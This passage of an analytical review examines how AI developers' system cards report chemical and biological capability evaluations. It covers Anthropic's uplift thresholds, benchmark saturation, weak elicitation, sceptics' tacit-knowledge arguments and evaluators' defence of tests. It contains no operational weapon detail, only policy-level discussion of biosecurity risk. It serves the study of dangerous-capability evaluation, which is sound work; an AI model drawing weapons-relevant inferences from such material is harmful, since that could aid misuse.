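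Anthropic gave much more detail about Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out dangerous capability in Opus 4, which it released with stronger safeguards as a precaution, but that it had ruled it out in Sonnet 4. For most of its tests, Anthropic also published a threshold:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
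|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with volunteers | up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | the same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | the experts' average, 22.1% | above | above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
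| LAB-Bench, four tasks | human level on all four | reached on three | approaching on three |

Sonnet 4's results were mixed. It passed the threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test. On both of the long tasks it landed in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own rule calls for further evaluation. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 remained below the "rule-in" threshold, which is true, but a rule-out requires a score under 50 per cent. On other tests Sonnet 4 was well below the threshold, and specialists from Deloitte, who questioned both models at length, found it similar to its predecessor. The verdict may well be right, but readers have no account of which tests decided it or how Anthropic weighed them.

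Stein-Perlman called two of these thresholds absurd, those for the planning trial and the knowledge questions. The threshold for the knowledge questions required a model to do better than the experts on 27 of 33. A model exactly as good as the experts should do better than they do on about half, which is 16 or 17, and both Claude models got 17. To reach 27, a model would have to be far better than the experts. If each question were a coin toss, an equally skilled model would reach 27 about once in 6,000 attempts. Yet Anthropic meant the model to stand in for a novice with AI help, who would presumably become dangerous well before surpassing people with PhDs in the field. How far this argument holds depends on how Anthropic calculated the experts' performance and treated ties. Anthropic itself considered the scoring unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

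The review also accuses the companies of weak elicitation, though the clearest examples in Stein-Perlman's posts come from outside biology. Meta concluded from low scores on a set of hacking tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt the field. When other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5 to 100 per cent. On part of a test of AI research skills, one of Anthropic's older models scored 21 per cent in Anthropic's testing and had scored 51 per cent in METR's. These cases show how large the error can be when a report leaves out how hard the evaluators tried, but they don't show that the biology scores were too low.

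*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked reports on the same three models more systematically, against the STREAM standard, and reached much the same result. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reviewers used a later model card, from the end of June 2025. Two of the three reviewers usually marked each test independently, all three then settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. On each company's best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. None of the three companies published a sample question, a full description of its elicitation, or the conditions under which it would have reached a different conclusion. Righetti and McCaslin both helped to write the standard, so they were not new to the dispute. The review covers only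 question sets and similar tests, not red-teaming or trials with volunteers.

Reed and colleagues then added published human scores to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though on one of the six the experts had faced a harder format than the model. With these scores, readers concerned about danger could see that the model was about as good as a specialist on these tests, not just better than the last Gemini.

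Reed and colleagues ask companies only to indicate in advance which results would cause serious concern. They do not ask them to let a score decide automatically, since developers may have good reasons for weighing the evidence as a whole. OpenAI already sets such "indicative thresholds" internally, so publishing them would take little work.

### Eight developers and the Virology Capabilities Test

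The widest review is Ho and Berg's June 2025 study for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which looked at eight developers. Ho and Berg found no published biological test results for four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Meta mentioned tests of its Llama 4 models but gave almost no details.

That left three developers to examine. Ho and Berg counted how many of the developers' biological tests were benchmarks, by which they mean closed questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up four of Anthropic's ten tests, two of OpenAI's four and four of Google DeepMind's five. Trials with people were much rarer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July tally of seven developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic, though OpenAI and Meta had run trials with earlier models.

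The shares matter because benchmark scores have risen. In early 2023, models were mostly below human experts on the public biology benchmarks that Ho and Berg charted. By mid-2025, they had clearly passed the experts on most of them and were approaching full marks. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score may mean either that the model is dangerous or only that it is good at tests. As scores rise, a developer that depends on benchmarks gradually loses the ability to rule out dangerous capabilities.

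Benchmarks also differ in how closely they resemble dangerous tasks. The questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy set resemble a science quiz, partly because its makers designed it for research on removing hazardous knowledge from models. ProtocolQA's makers inserted errors into published protocols for the model to find. Ho and Berg object that these may not resemble the errors people make in practice, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Better reporting would not fix these faults in the tests.

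Outside reviewers have a higher opinion of the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It presents practical problems from virology laboratories, often with an image, and asks what went wrong. The questions target tacit knowledge that someone working with animal viruses would need, and SecureBio tried to write ones whose answers are not on the internet. SecureBio recommends a format in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Guessing rarely works in this format, because on a question with five statements, a guesser has one chance in five of picking a single right answer but only one in 32 of classifying all five correctly.

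That is why the human scores look so low. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions from their own specialities, with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent.

A test's format can also hide differences between models. For its o3 system card, OpenAI used an early version of the test in which the model picked one answer. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on it. When SecureBio tested the two models in the harder format, o3 got 44 per cent and o1 got 35. Both sets of figures are correct, but the easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between good models, and OpenAI did not warn readers of this possibility. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card appeared, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. Still, anyone who read only OpenAI's figures would have missed a real improvement in virology troubleshooting.

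Anthropic used the hard format and declared the test saturated because even its previous model had passed the human experts. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score then was 43.8 per cent and half the questions could hardly be faulty. The two sides seem to mean different things by "saturated". The test could no longer rule anything out once models had passed its threshold, which was the experts' average, but it still had plenty of room to measure progress. *Section 2*, outside notes on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 57.4 per cent for that model and 48.3 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

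This benchmark has the clearest link to a threat model of the three that developers used most, and it is the hardest to dismiss. If a model troubleshoots virology problems better on paper than virologists do, lack of that kind of knowledge is no longer a safeguard. Ho and Berg accept that the result strengthens the concern, but they are wary of inferring real uplift from any set of questions. Like nearly all the published tests, this one leaves out hands-on skills and access to a laboratory.

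### The fivefold threshold in Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic's trial with volunteers measured uplift directly, which should have made it easier to interpret. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, which Anthropic has not published.

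The group without the model averaged 25 per cent, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic divided each score by the baseline and called the result "total uplift". For Opus 4:

total uplift = 63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic's published figure is 2.53, presumably from unrounded scores. It had decided that a total uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Ho and Berg noticed what this implies:

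5 × 25% = 125%

If 100 per cent is the highest possible score, even a perfect plan would have given a total uplift of only 4, so nobody could have reached the threshold.

The system card bears them out on the figures: the fivefold threshold and the 25 per cent baseline both appear there, a few lines apart. It also offers an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, without defining the term. The natural reading is the difference between the two scores, but 80 points on top of 25 makes 105 per cent, which is also impossible. Ho and Berg suggest another formula:

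raw uplift = (score with the model − score without it) ÷ score with the model

This gives exactly 0.8 when the score with the model is five times the baseline, so it fits Anthropic's wording well. But it also makes the second threshold equivalent to the first, so the second still requires 125 per cent.

The fivefold threshold might make sense if the rubric allowed scores above 100 per cent, but Anthropic did not give the range. Anthropic also wrote that written trials are much weaker stand-ins for a real attack, but that it had adopted "a similar uplift threshold" to be conservative. This suggests that the threshold began as a multiple of an attacker's chance of success. That chance can grow fivefold, for instance from 1 to 5 per cent, but a rubric score that starts at 25 per cent cannot if the maximum is 100, so the threshold would no longer have made sense when Anthropic applied it to scores.

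Anthropic's lower threshold does work. It considered the risk acceptable up to a total uplift of 2.8, which corresponds to a score of 70 per cent. Opus 4's group scored seven points below that, so on a literal reading the model passed. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result too close to rule out the risk. The margin of error on the group's score was 13 points either way, which supports that decision.

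The baseline is even less reliable. It also had a margin of 13 points, so the true figure might be anywhere from 12 to 38 per cent. With Opus 4's score held at 63, total uplift would be 5.3 if the baseline were 12 per cent and 1.7 if it were 38. The baseline came from only eight to ten people using a search engine, and their results could determine whether the same performance by the people with Claude counted as a significant added risk or as comfortably acceptable.

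Another weakness of average scores here is that a plan can earn 63 per cent and still be useless. All the participants, with or without Claude, made what the graders called critical failures. Anthropic reported these failures separately, but its threshold refers only to the scores.

The threat model here was reasonably clear. It specified a non-expert with a computer, two days, a stated task and an internet baseline. The test was weaker because it involved few people and only written work. The reporting was worst, because readers cannot tell where the thresholds came from or what the top score was. Ho and Berg accept that secrecy may justify withholding the rubric, but it is hard to see how anyone could misuse the range of possible scores. Reviewers could criticize Anthropic's arithmetic because the company had published enough of it to check, while Ho and Berg note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind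 and Meta gave no clear thresholds for individual tests.

### What later system cards changed

The clearest improvement came in December 2024, when OpenAI reported the expert scores for its tacit knowledge test. OpenAI also added 50 open-ended questions based on problems virologists and molecular biologists had met in their own work. For o3, it changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended, and Reed and colleagues single out its explanation of that change as very clear. These changes match Righetti's criticisms, although OpenAI may have planned them anyway. But progress was uneven. According to Ho and Berg, the biology section of the o3 card was much shorter than the one for o1, while Anthropic's biology section grew from a few paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4.

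Anthropic did not change the fivefold threshold. It revised the Claude 4 system card in July and September 2025. The changes listed in Anthropic's *System Card* include a new footnote, formatting and corrected figures for a coding test, but nothing about the planning trial. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, describes the trial again. It calls written trials "imperfect proxies" and emphasises the higher scores and fewer critical failures, but does not mention the threshold.

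By 2026 Anthropic was giving critical failures more prominence. In a virology trial that *Section 2* summarises, people with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Claude Opus 4.6. A count of critical failures is easier to relate to a real attempt than a ratio of scores, because a plan with none might work. The control group scored 27 per cent, so a fivefold rise was again impossible.

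Later in 2025, Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to accept that their most powerful models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. The companies now based their case for safety on blocking misuse and preventing theft. This made some of the earlier complaints less pressing, because a company that no longer claims to have ruled out such help for novices doesn't need to explain which test score would have changed its conclusion.

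But companies still claim to rule out risks at their higher thresholds, and reviewers still find gaps in those claims. In 2026, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's conclusion that this model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but objected that it relied heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons. They also objected that the human participants in one automated test may have had two to ten times the resources given to the model. Anthropic had also disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological findings, though it had given outsiders access to a near-final version of the model to assess other risks.

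## The sceptics' argument: the assumed path to harm is itself unproven

Some researchers doubt that an AI model that answers biology questions well would help an attacker much, because they think attackers mostly fail at tasks a model can't do for them. If they are right, a developer could fully specify the attacker, path and baseline in its system card and still be measuring help with a step that isn't the main obstacle.

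Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make this argument most systematically in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. The thirteen authors work at universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, and the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. They asked whether published threat models are sound and whether the methods for testing them are robust. They concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons.

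### Two threat models and the evidence for them

Peppin and colleagues describe an attack as a "biorisk chain". Someone forms a malicious intention, has an idea for an attack, turns that idea into biological data such as a genome, turns the data into a living agent, grows and tests the agent, and releases it. Most of the research they found assumes that AI would help with this chain in one of two ways.

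One assumption is that a language model helps people find information and plan. Peppin and colleagues found four studies of this, by Soice and colleagues, RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | 9 to 12 students | No | potential for uplift |
| RAND | 45, with varied expertise | Yes | no statistically significant uplift |
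| OpenAI, on GPT-4 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | no statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, on Claude 3 | not stated | Yes | "minor uplift", significance unclear |

Soice and colleagues had no internet-only group, so their study can't show what the models added. RAND included one, and the groups with a model did not produce significantly higher-scoring plans. Three of the four studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so they are less independent than they appear. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had traced how better information affects the later steps on the path to harm.

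They infer that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk, but these studies cannot show that. Chance could explain a result that is not statistically significant, and in a small trial it could explain even a large difference. Suppose that 10 per cent of people succeed without a model and 20 per cent with one. A trial with 50 people in each group would find no statistically significant difference about seven times in ten. The studies do support the weaker conclusion that nobody had demonstrated the danger.

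The other assumption is that attackers would design new toxins or pathogens with biological tools, which are AI systems trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. Peppin and colleagues object that these tools still fail in unexpected ways. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, produces structures that work less well than laboratory-measured ones in some drug-design tasks. The training data are expensive and scattered, and using the tools well takes advanced expertise. Peppin and colleagues conclude that the risk comes mainly from states and other sophisticated users.

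Part of this argument is now out of date. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that researchers have since used AI to create viruses that are new to science, although these are more than 90 per cent similar to existing viruses that infect bacteria. The point about physical work has held up better. In June 2026, Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* still described the step from a digital design to a working physical protein as the largest barrier.

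The evidence on language models is old too. *How to solve AI biosecurity* points out that the review first appeared in December 2024, and that by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to its High threshold. This is a fair objection to claims about today's models, but it is weaker against the sceptics' underlying argument. The tests OpenAI cited for its new view measured what the model could answer, and the sceptics don't accept that such tests reveal the danger.

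Peppin and colleagues recommend that researchers analyse the whole chain and concentrate on models built or adapted for biology, rather than on all general-purpose models. They want policymakers to aim for more precise threat models and realistic tests with clear controls, rather than mandate assessments that lack validity. For biological tools, they also suggest training a model only on data from before a certain date and testing it on later problems, to help separate real ability from memory.

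### Hand skills and equipped laboratories

The sceptics' doubts centre on two things that text cannot supply, trained hands and a laboratory.

Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, illustrates the first with pipetting, the routine transfer of small, exact amounts of liquid. Students sometimes need more than fifty tries before it works. A written protocol may include the instruction to pipette "gently", but how gently depends on the molecule, the volume and the liquid. A trace of contamination usually makes no difference in chemistry, but in biology a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture within hours. A beginner may not understand for weeks why the work keeps failing.

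Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the historical case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. The Soviet Union wanted a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan to produce an anthrax weapon. The staff were professionals with state support, and they received samples and extensive protocols. They still could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute that had designed it came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the whole effort took five.

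Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some know-how belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it, some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some is part of how an organisation works. A covert group usually starts with little of this know-how, and secrecy makes it harder to learn. An AI model's instructions don't fill the gap, because a beginner can't tell which of them are wrong, and even correct instructions have to be adapted to local equipment and materials.

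The Soviet case is strong evidence that a particular weapon is hard to reproduce at industrial scale. It is weaker evidence about someone who would settle for a much cruder weapon, and how much weaker depends on the level of harm the threshold specifies.

The second objection is that the infrastructure is hard to obtain. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that a suitable laboratory is expensive to equip and hard to acquire unnoticed. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

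No question set, however good, can measure how much a lack of hand skills or equipment would hold someone back. In a troubleshooting question, the model has to explain why an experiment went wrong. Someone else has already found the laboratory, done the pipetting, noticed the failure and described it clearly. A model would therefore get the same score whether hand skills and equipment were minor inconveniences or stopped nearly everyone. This is a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and written planning trials have the same problem.

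Some developers and test makers accept this limit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores of 58.6 to 78.2 per cent for several models on the chemistry questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, where guessing would earn 25 per cent. It adds that higher accuracy alone does not demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, addresses the objection that equipment and materials are the "true" bottleneck. It answers that automation and outsourcing may remove that bottleneck, that some knowledge helps people get around it, and that knowing about more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if it remains. These are good reasons to test knowledge, but they don't establish how much the knowledge measured by a given score raises the risk today.

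### How much know-how can be put into words

Part of the dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" includes. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes "somatic" knowledge, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette, from "weak" tacit knowledge, which people could write down but usually don't, and "communal" knowledge, which comes from combining several fields. It predicts that AI will help with weak and communal knowledge but do little for somatic knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would disagree about communal knowledge, though the two works seem to use the word differently. A model may well combine what virologists and engineers have written, but it lacks the experience of working in the team whose habits made a process succeed.

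There is good evidence that models have much of the "weak" kind of tacit knowledge. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in early 2026, SecureBio's Jasper Götting suggested that people may call such knowledge tacit only because they need years of experience to remember so many scattered facts, whereas a model does not. Outside biology, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can work out experts' unwritten reasoning from their decisions and express it in words that help novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also accepts that AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. All this evidence concerns judgement, however, and leaves open the question of hand skills.

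Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and use the case to identify what such projects need and what a model could explain in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 and found that the models gave accurate guidance on recreating a known virus. The explosives case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work alone. But the case comes from chemistry, where, if Olvera is right, small contaminations matter much less than in biology. The accuracy of the models' guidance does not answer the sceptics' main objection, which applies even to instructions without errors.

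The most direct reply on hand skills comes from SecureBio. In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, and four colleagues ranked laboratory skills by how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques, such as pipetting | days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order; recognising common failures | weeks to months |
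| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | years |

They agree that the basic skills are real barriers for novices, but they hold that the simplest route to misuse needs only those skills, which many people have. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems.

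Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could accept every figure in the table and still disagree, because the Soviet plant's difficulties were mostly those in the table's last two rows. The dispute is therefore about the threat model, specifically which skills the easiest dangerous path requires, and no one can answer that fully in public without describing the path. Laboratory trials offer some indirect evidence, although Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute part of one trial's disappointing result to wrong advice from the models.

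### People who already have a laboratory

Ho and Berg respond to the infrastructure objection by arguing that many people already have access to a laboratory, and that an attacker may not need such a well-equipped one.

The first reply works, but it assumes an attacker who works in a virology laboratory and so has considerable training, whereas most developers' lower thresholds concern people with little training. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed did worry more about sophisticated actors than about novices, and its example was a disgruntled virology postdoc. A developer concerned about such a person should test how much a model helps trained biologists, not beginners.

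People with the relevant skills have existed for decades, which the sceptics find reassuring. According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the magazine that having the skills to use a biological weapon does not necessarily mean wanting to use one. Batalis also said that history contains fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge has prevented more. That uncertainty weakens any confident claim about the risk, including the sceptics' own.

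Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) quotes an expert, Jha, who agrees that there are many barriers but asks how likely it is that nobody at all will get past them in the next five years. A rough calculation shows why the question is hard to dismiss. Take the estimate of 30,000 capable people, and suppose that each has one chance in 100,000 of carrying out an attack within five years, independently of the others:

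chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^30,000 ≈ 26%

If each person's chance is one in ten million, the result is 0.3 per cent. Both individual chances are invented, and both seem negligible. Nobody has the data to choose between them or to work out how far an AI model would change either.

Automation could weaken both physical objections. Olvera concedes that even the most sceptical experts interviewed for the essay expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer one day. Automated laboratories still need experts to calibrate them for each new task, so they don't yet help beginners much.

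### What to do while the evidence is missing

Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that AI may add to the danger even though this has not been proven. They write that dismissing the possibility "would be irresponsible" and describe biological harm from AI as a future risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, and that the law or other rules often prohibit testing. A review of published studies would therefore find little evidence, whether the danger was large or small.

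The sceptics largely agree with the critics of risk labels about how to read a test result. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants analysts to establish which stage a technology helps with, whether the effect lasts beyond that stage and what expertise it requires. CSIS's list of what an evaluation should measure is similar. Neither group thinks a reader can infer a danger from a reported "uplift" without these details.

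They disagree about who bears the burden of proof in the meantime. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models often reached expert level on biology tasks done at a computer. It concludes that governments and developers must either show that models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or install much stronger guardrails. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts the burden on those who want to regulate, arguing that rules for AI should follow from observing what scientists can and cannot do with it, and that governments should concentrate on measures that disrupt weapons programmes whatever technology they rely on. Export controls already do this, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to add a verification mechanism with on-site inspections. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, calls AI-aided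 bioweapons a "distant" possibility and likewise thinks that threat assessment pays too much attention to the technology itself.

Some of those involved have a stake in the answer. Three of the Peppin review's authors work for Cohere, whose safety framework concentrates on risks that are "known, measured, or observable" (Cohere, 2025). SecureBio builds the tests whose relevance the sceptics question. Their arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

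The sceptics have a stronger case against treating high scores as proof of danger than against taking precautions. Ho and Berg accept the physical objections as partly valid and still think Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards. Stephen Casper co-authored the Peppin review but has also warned against asking for too much proof. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall that calls for better evidence helped to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels, and argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence about the risks. Such rules could require the controlled studies that Peppin and colleagues found missing, without assuming their results in advance.

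## The evaluators' defence: general tests can still rule danger out

Laboratory trials are too expensive to repeat for every new model, and the people who build cheaper tests argue that this is why their tests matter. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* makes this case most fully. It accepts much of what critics say about the gap between passing a test and carrying out an attack, but holds that tests are better evidence than argument alone and that a low score can show that a model lacks an ability it would need to be dangerous.

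### Four tiers of evidence

SecureBio ranks the possible evidence about AI and biological weapons as follows.

| Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | little | do not persuade anyone even slightly sceptical |
| Tests of the model | tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build a benchmark, much less to run it | poorly understood link to real harm |
| Laboratory trials with people | millions of dollars | too slow to repeat for each model, and easy to design badly |
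| Actual attacks or near misses | possibly a catastrophe | hard to prove that AI made the difference |

The second tier includes question sets, long interrogations by experts and simulated research tasks. SecureBio compares it to test-tube studies in drug development, which are more informative than reasoning about how a drug should work and much cheaper than a clinical trial.

Trials are stronger evidence, but even a well-run trial may not convince someone who is worried about a different kind of attacker from the one it studied. An official concerned about people with some training, for example, will learn little from a trial that measures uplift among novices. The critics' demand that evaluators specify the attacker therefore applies to trials as well as to cheaper forms of evidence.

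Even after an actual attack, investigators might struggle to show that a model's help was decisive. SecureBio guesses that the first attackers would be people who could almost have carried out an attack without AI.

SecureBio concludes that people who dismiss tests wholesale are demanding evidence that is too expensive for the field to produce as fast as new models appear. This is a good answer to critics who want to abandon the tests, but most want developers to explain what the tests represent, which costs far less than running a trial.

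### Why one failure can cover every attacker

The claim about bad scores is the part of the defence that bears most directly on the critics' argument. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. On every path to harm that evaluators worry about, the attacker needs the model to supply a certain ability.
2. A model with that ability would reach at least a certain score on the test, provided that evaluators drew out its full ability.
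3. Evaluators did draw out this model's full ability, and it scored well below that level.
4. So the model lacks the ability.
5. So it cannot give the help that any of these paths requires.

If the premises are true, evaluators don't have to choose a threat model. A model that cannot work out why a cell culture died cannot coach anyone through fixing it, whether that person is a student or a member of a well-funded sect. This reconstruction is stronger than SecureBio's own claim, which is only that such a failure increases confidence that the model poses no corresponding risk.

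General tests are also practical because evaluators can reuse them if a different kind of attack becomes the main worry. Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio tries to measure one capability with each test and then combines tests to cover a particular kind of attack.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) relies on similar reasoning. It again calls the information in its multiple-choice questions "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause harm, and treats lower scores as an indirect sign that a model is less likely to be able to help.

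### What a high score does to the argument

The argument can only rule danger out. If the model scores well, the third premise is false and the conclusion no longer follows. A high score does not show that the model is dangerous either, because an ability can be necessary for harm without being sufficient.

Some invented numbers show how much is lost. Suppose that, before any test, evaluators see a 20 per cent chance that a model could give dangerous help. A model that could do so would get a low score only 5 per cent of the time. A harmless model would get one 90 per cent of the time, because the test is hard. Then

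chance of danger after a low score = (0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.4%.

A few years later, models have become so good at such questions that even a harmless one gets a high score 90 per cent of the time, while a dangerous one does so 95 per cent of the time. Then

chance of danger after a high score = (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 21%.

The evaluators started at 20 per cent, so they have learned almost nothing. A low score would still be reassuring, but they will rarely see one.

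The leading models have reached this stage on many knowledge tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average, and 81 and 87 per cent on two long virology tasks. Anthropic considers any score above 80 per cent on those tasks notable. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Google still publishes multiple-choice scores, but does not cite them when it sums up why Gemini 3 Pro stayed below its CBRN threshold. It cites red-teaming, open-ended questions, a laboratory trial and other outside testing instead.

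Harder questions can help a test distinguish between strong models again, though perhaps not for long. Donoughe, who used to direct SecureBio's AI work, points out in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that experts write the questions and check the answers, so once models outperform the best experts, such tests have no "dynamic range" left. Donoughe suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments, so that their answers can be checked against what actually happens. That would not work for judging a new idea or a choice of research direction, whose value may take years to become clear.

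Evaluators can still rule out danger for weaker models and for higher thresholds. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare specialists, which would be enough to rule out the threshold because the threshold requires the model to replace them. Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch. But this evidence comes largely from experts working with the model, not from general question sets. Some of Anthropic's other evidence weighs against its conclusion. In a defensive exercise about a crop disease, graders could not reliably tell the plans of generalist biologists who used the model from those of teams that included specialists, although the specialists kept a modest edge.

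### Whether the tested knowledge is necessary

Google calls the link between low scores and safety an "underlying assumption". It holds only if an attack requires the knowledge being tested and the attacker also needs to get that knowledge from the model. A virology postdoc already knows how to troubleshoot a virus culture, so a model that failed every virology question might still help the postdoc with unfamiliar software or with planning.

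Outside testers found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users in chemistry and biology, but that it gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. The users it might help were those who depended least on it for basic knowledge. Google judged the time saved too small to matter. That may well be right, but a test of knowledge could not have shown it.

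Each test also covers only part of a broad risk category. SecureBio says in its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 that the Virology Capabilities Test excludes both general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. A low score would be good evidence that a model could not help much with practical virology. But it would tell evaluators little about toxins and nothing about chemical or nuclear weapons, so they could not use it to judge "CBRN uplift" as a whole.

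A harder test does not solve this problem. SecureBio's World-Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Human experts score below 15 per cent, according to Donoughe's colleague Ben Mueller in the same post, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 per cent. A score of zero would have been reassuring about work that requires such rare knowledge, but not about a known threat that a competent graduate could understand.

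Evaluators would ideally use a test that is both hard for today's models and relevant to every attacker, but it is not obvious that one exists. The abilities that every dangerous path requires tend to be basic ones that models acquired some time ago, while those that models still lack tend to be specialised and required by only some paths.

The defence also depends on threat models. Evaluators can claim that an ability is necessary on every path of concern only if someone has examined all the paths. They may not need to choose between the paths, but they need a list of them, and readers can reasonably ask what is on it. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the programme of a group that compares biological tests across countries, comes close to the critics' position. It holds that inferring a change in risk requires a specified attacker, setting and pathway,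 along with evidence that the measured ability would weaken a bottleneck or make the harm worse.

### What weak elicitation does to a low score

SecureBio admits several faults in tests, but they do not all threaten a rule-out equally. Some raise scores. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, and Chan and colleagues note that simple features such as sequence length are enough to solve some tests based on genetic data. These faults can cause a false alarm, but they cannot make a capable model look incapable. Weak elicitation can hide a model's ability and so lead to a mistaken rule-out, which SecureBio considers much worse than a false alarm.

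In the invented example, suppose the evaluators made so little effort that a dangerous model would get a low score half the time instead of 5 per cent of the time. A low score would then reduce the chance that the model was dangerous only from 20 to about 12 per cent. The reported score would be the same in both cases, so a reader could not tell them apart without knowing how hard the evaluators had tried.

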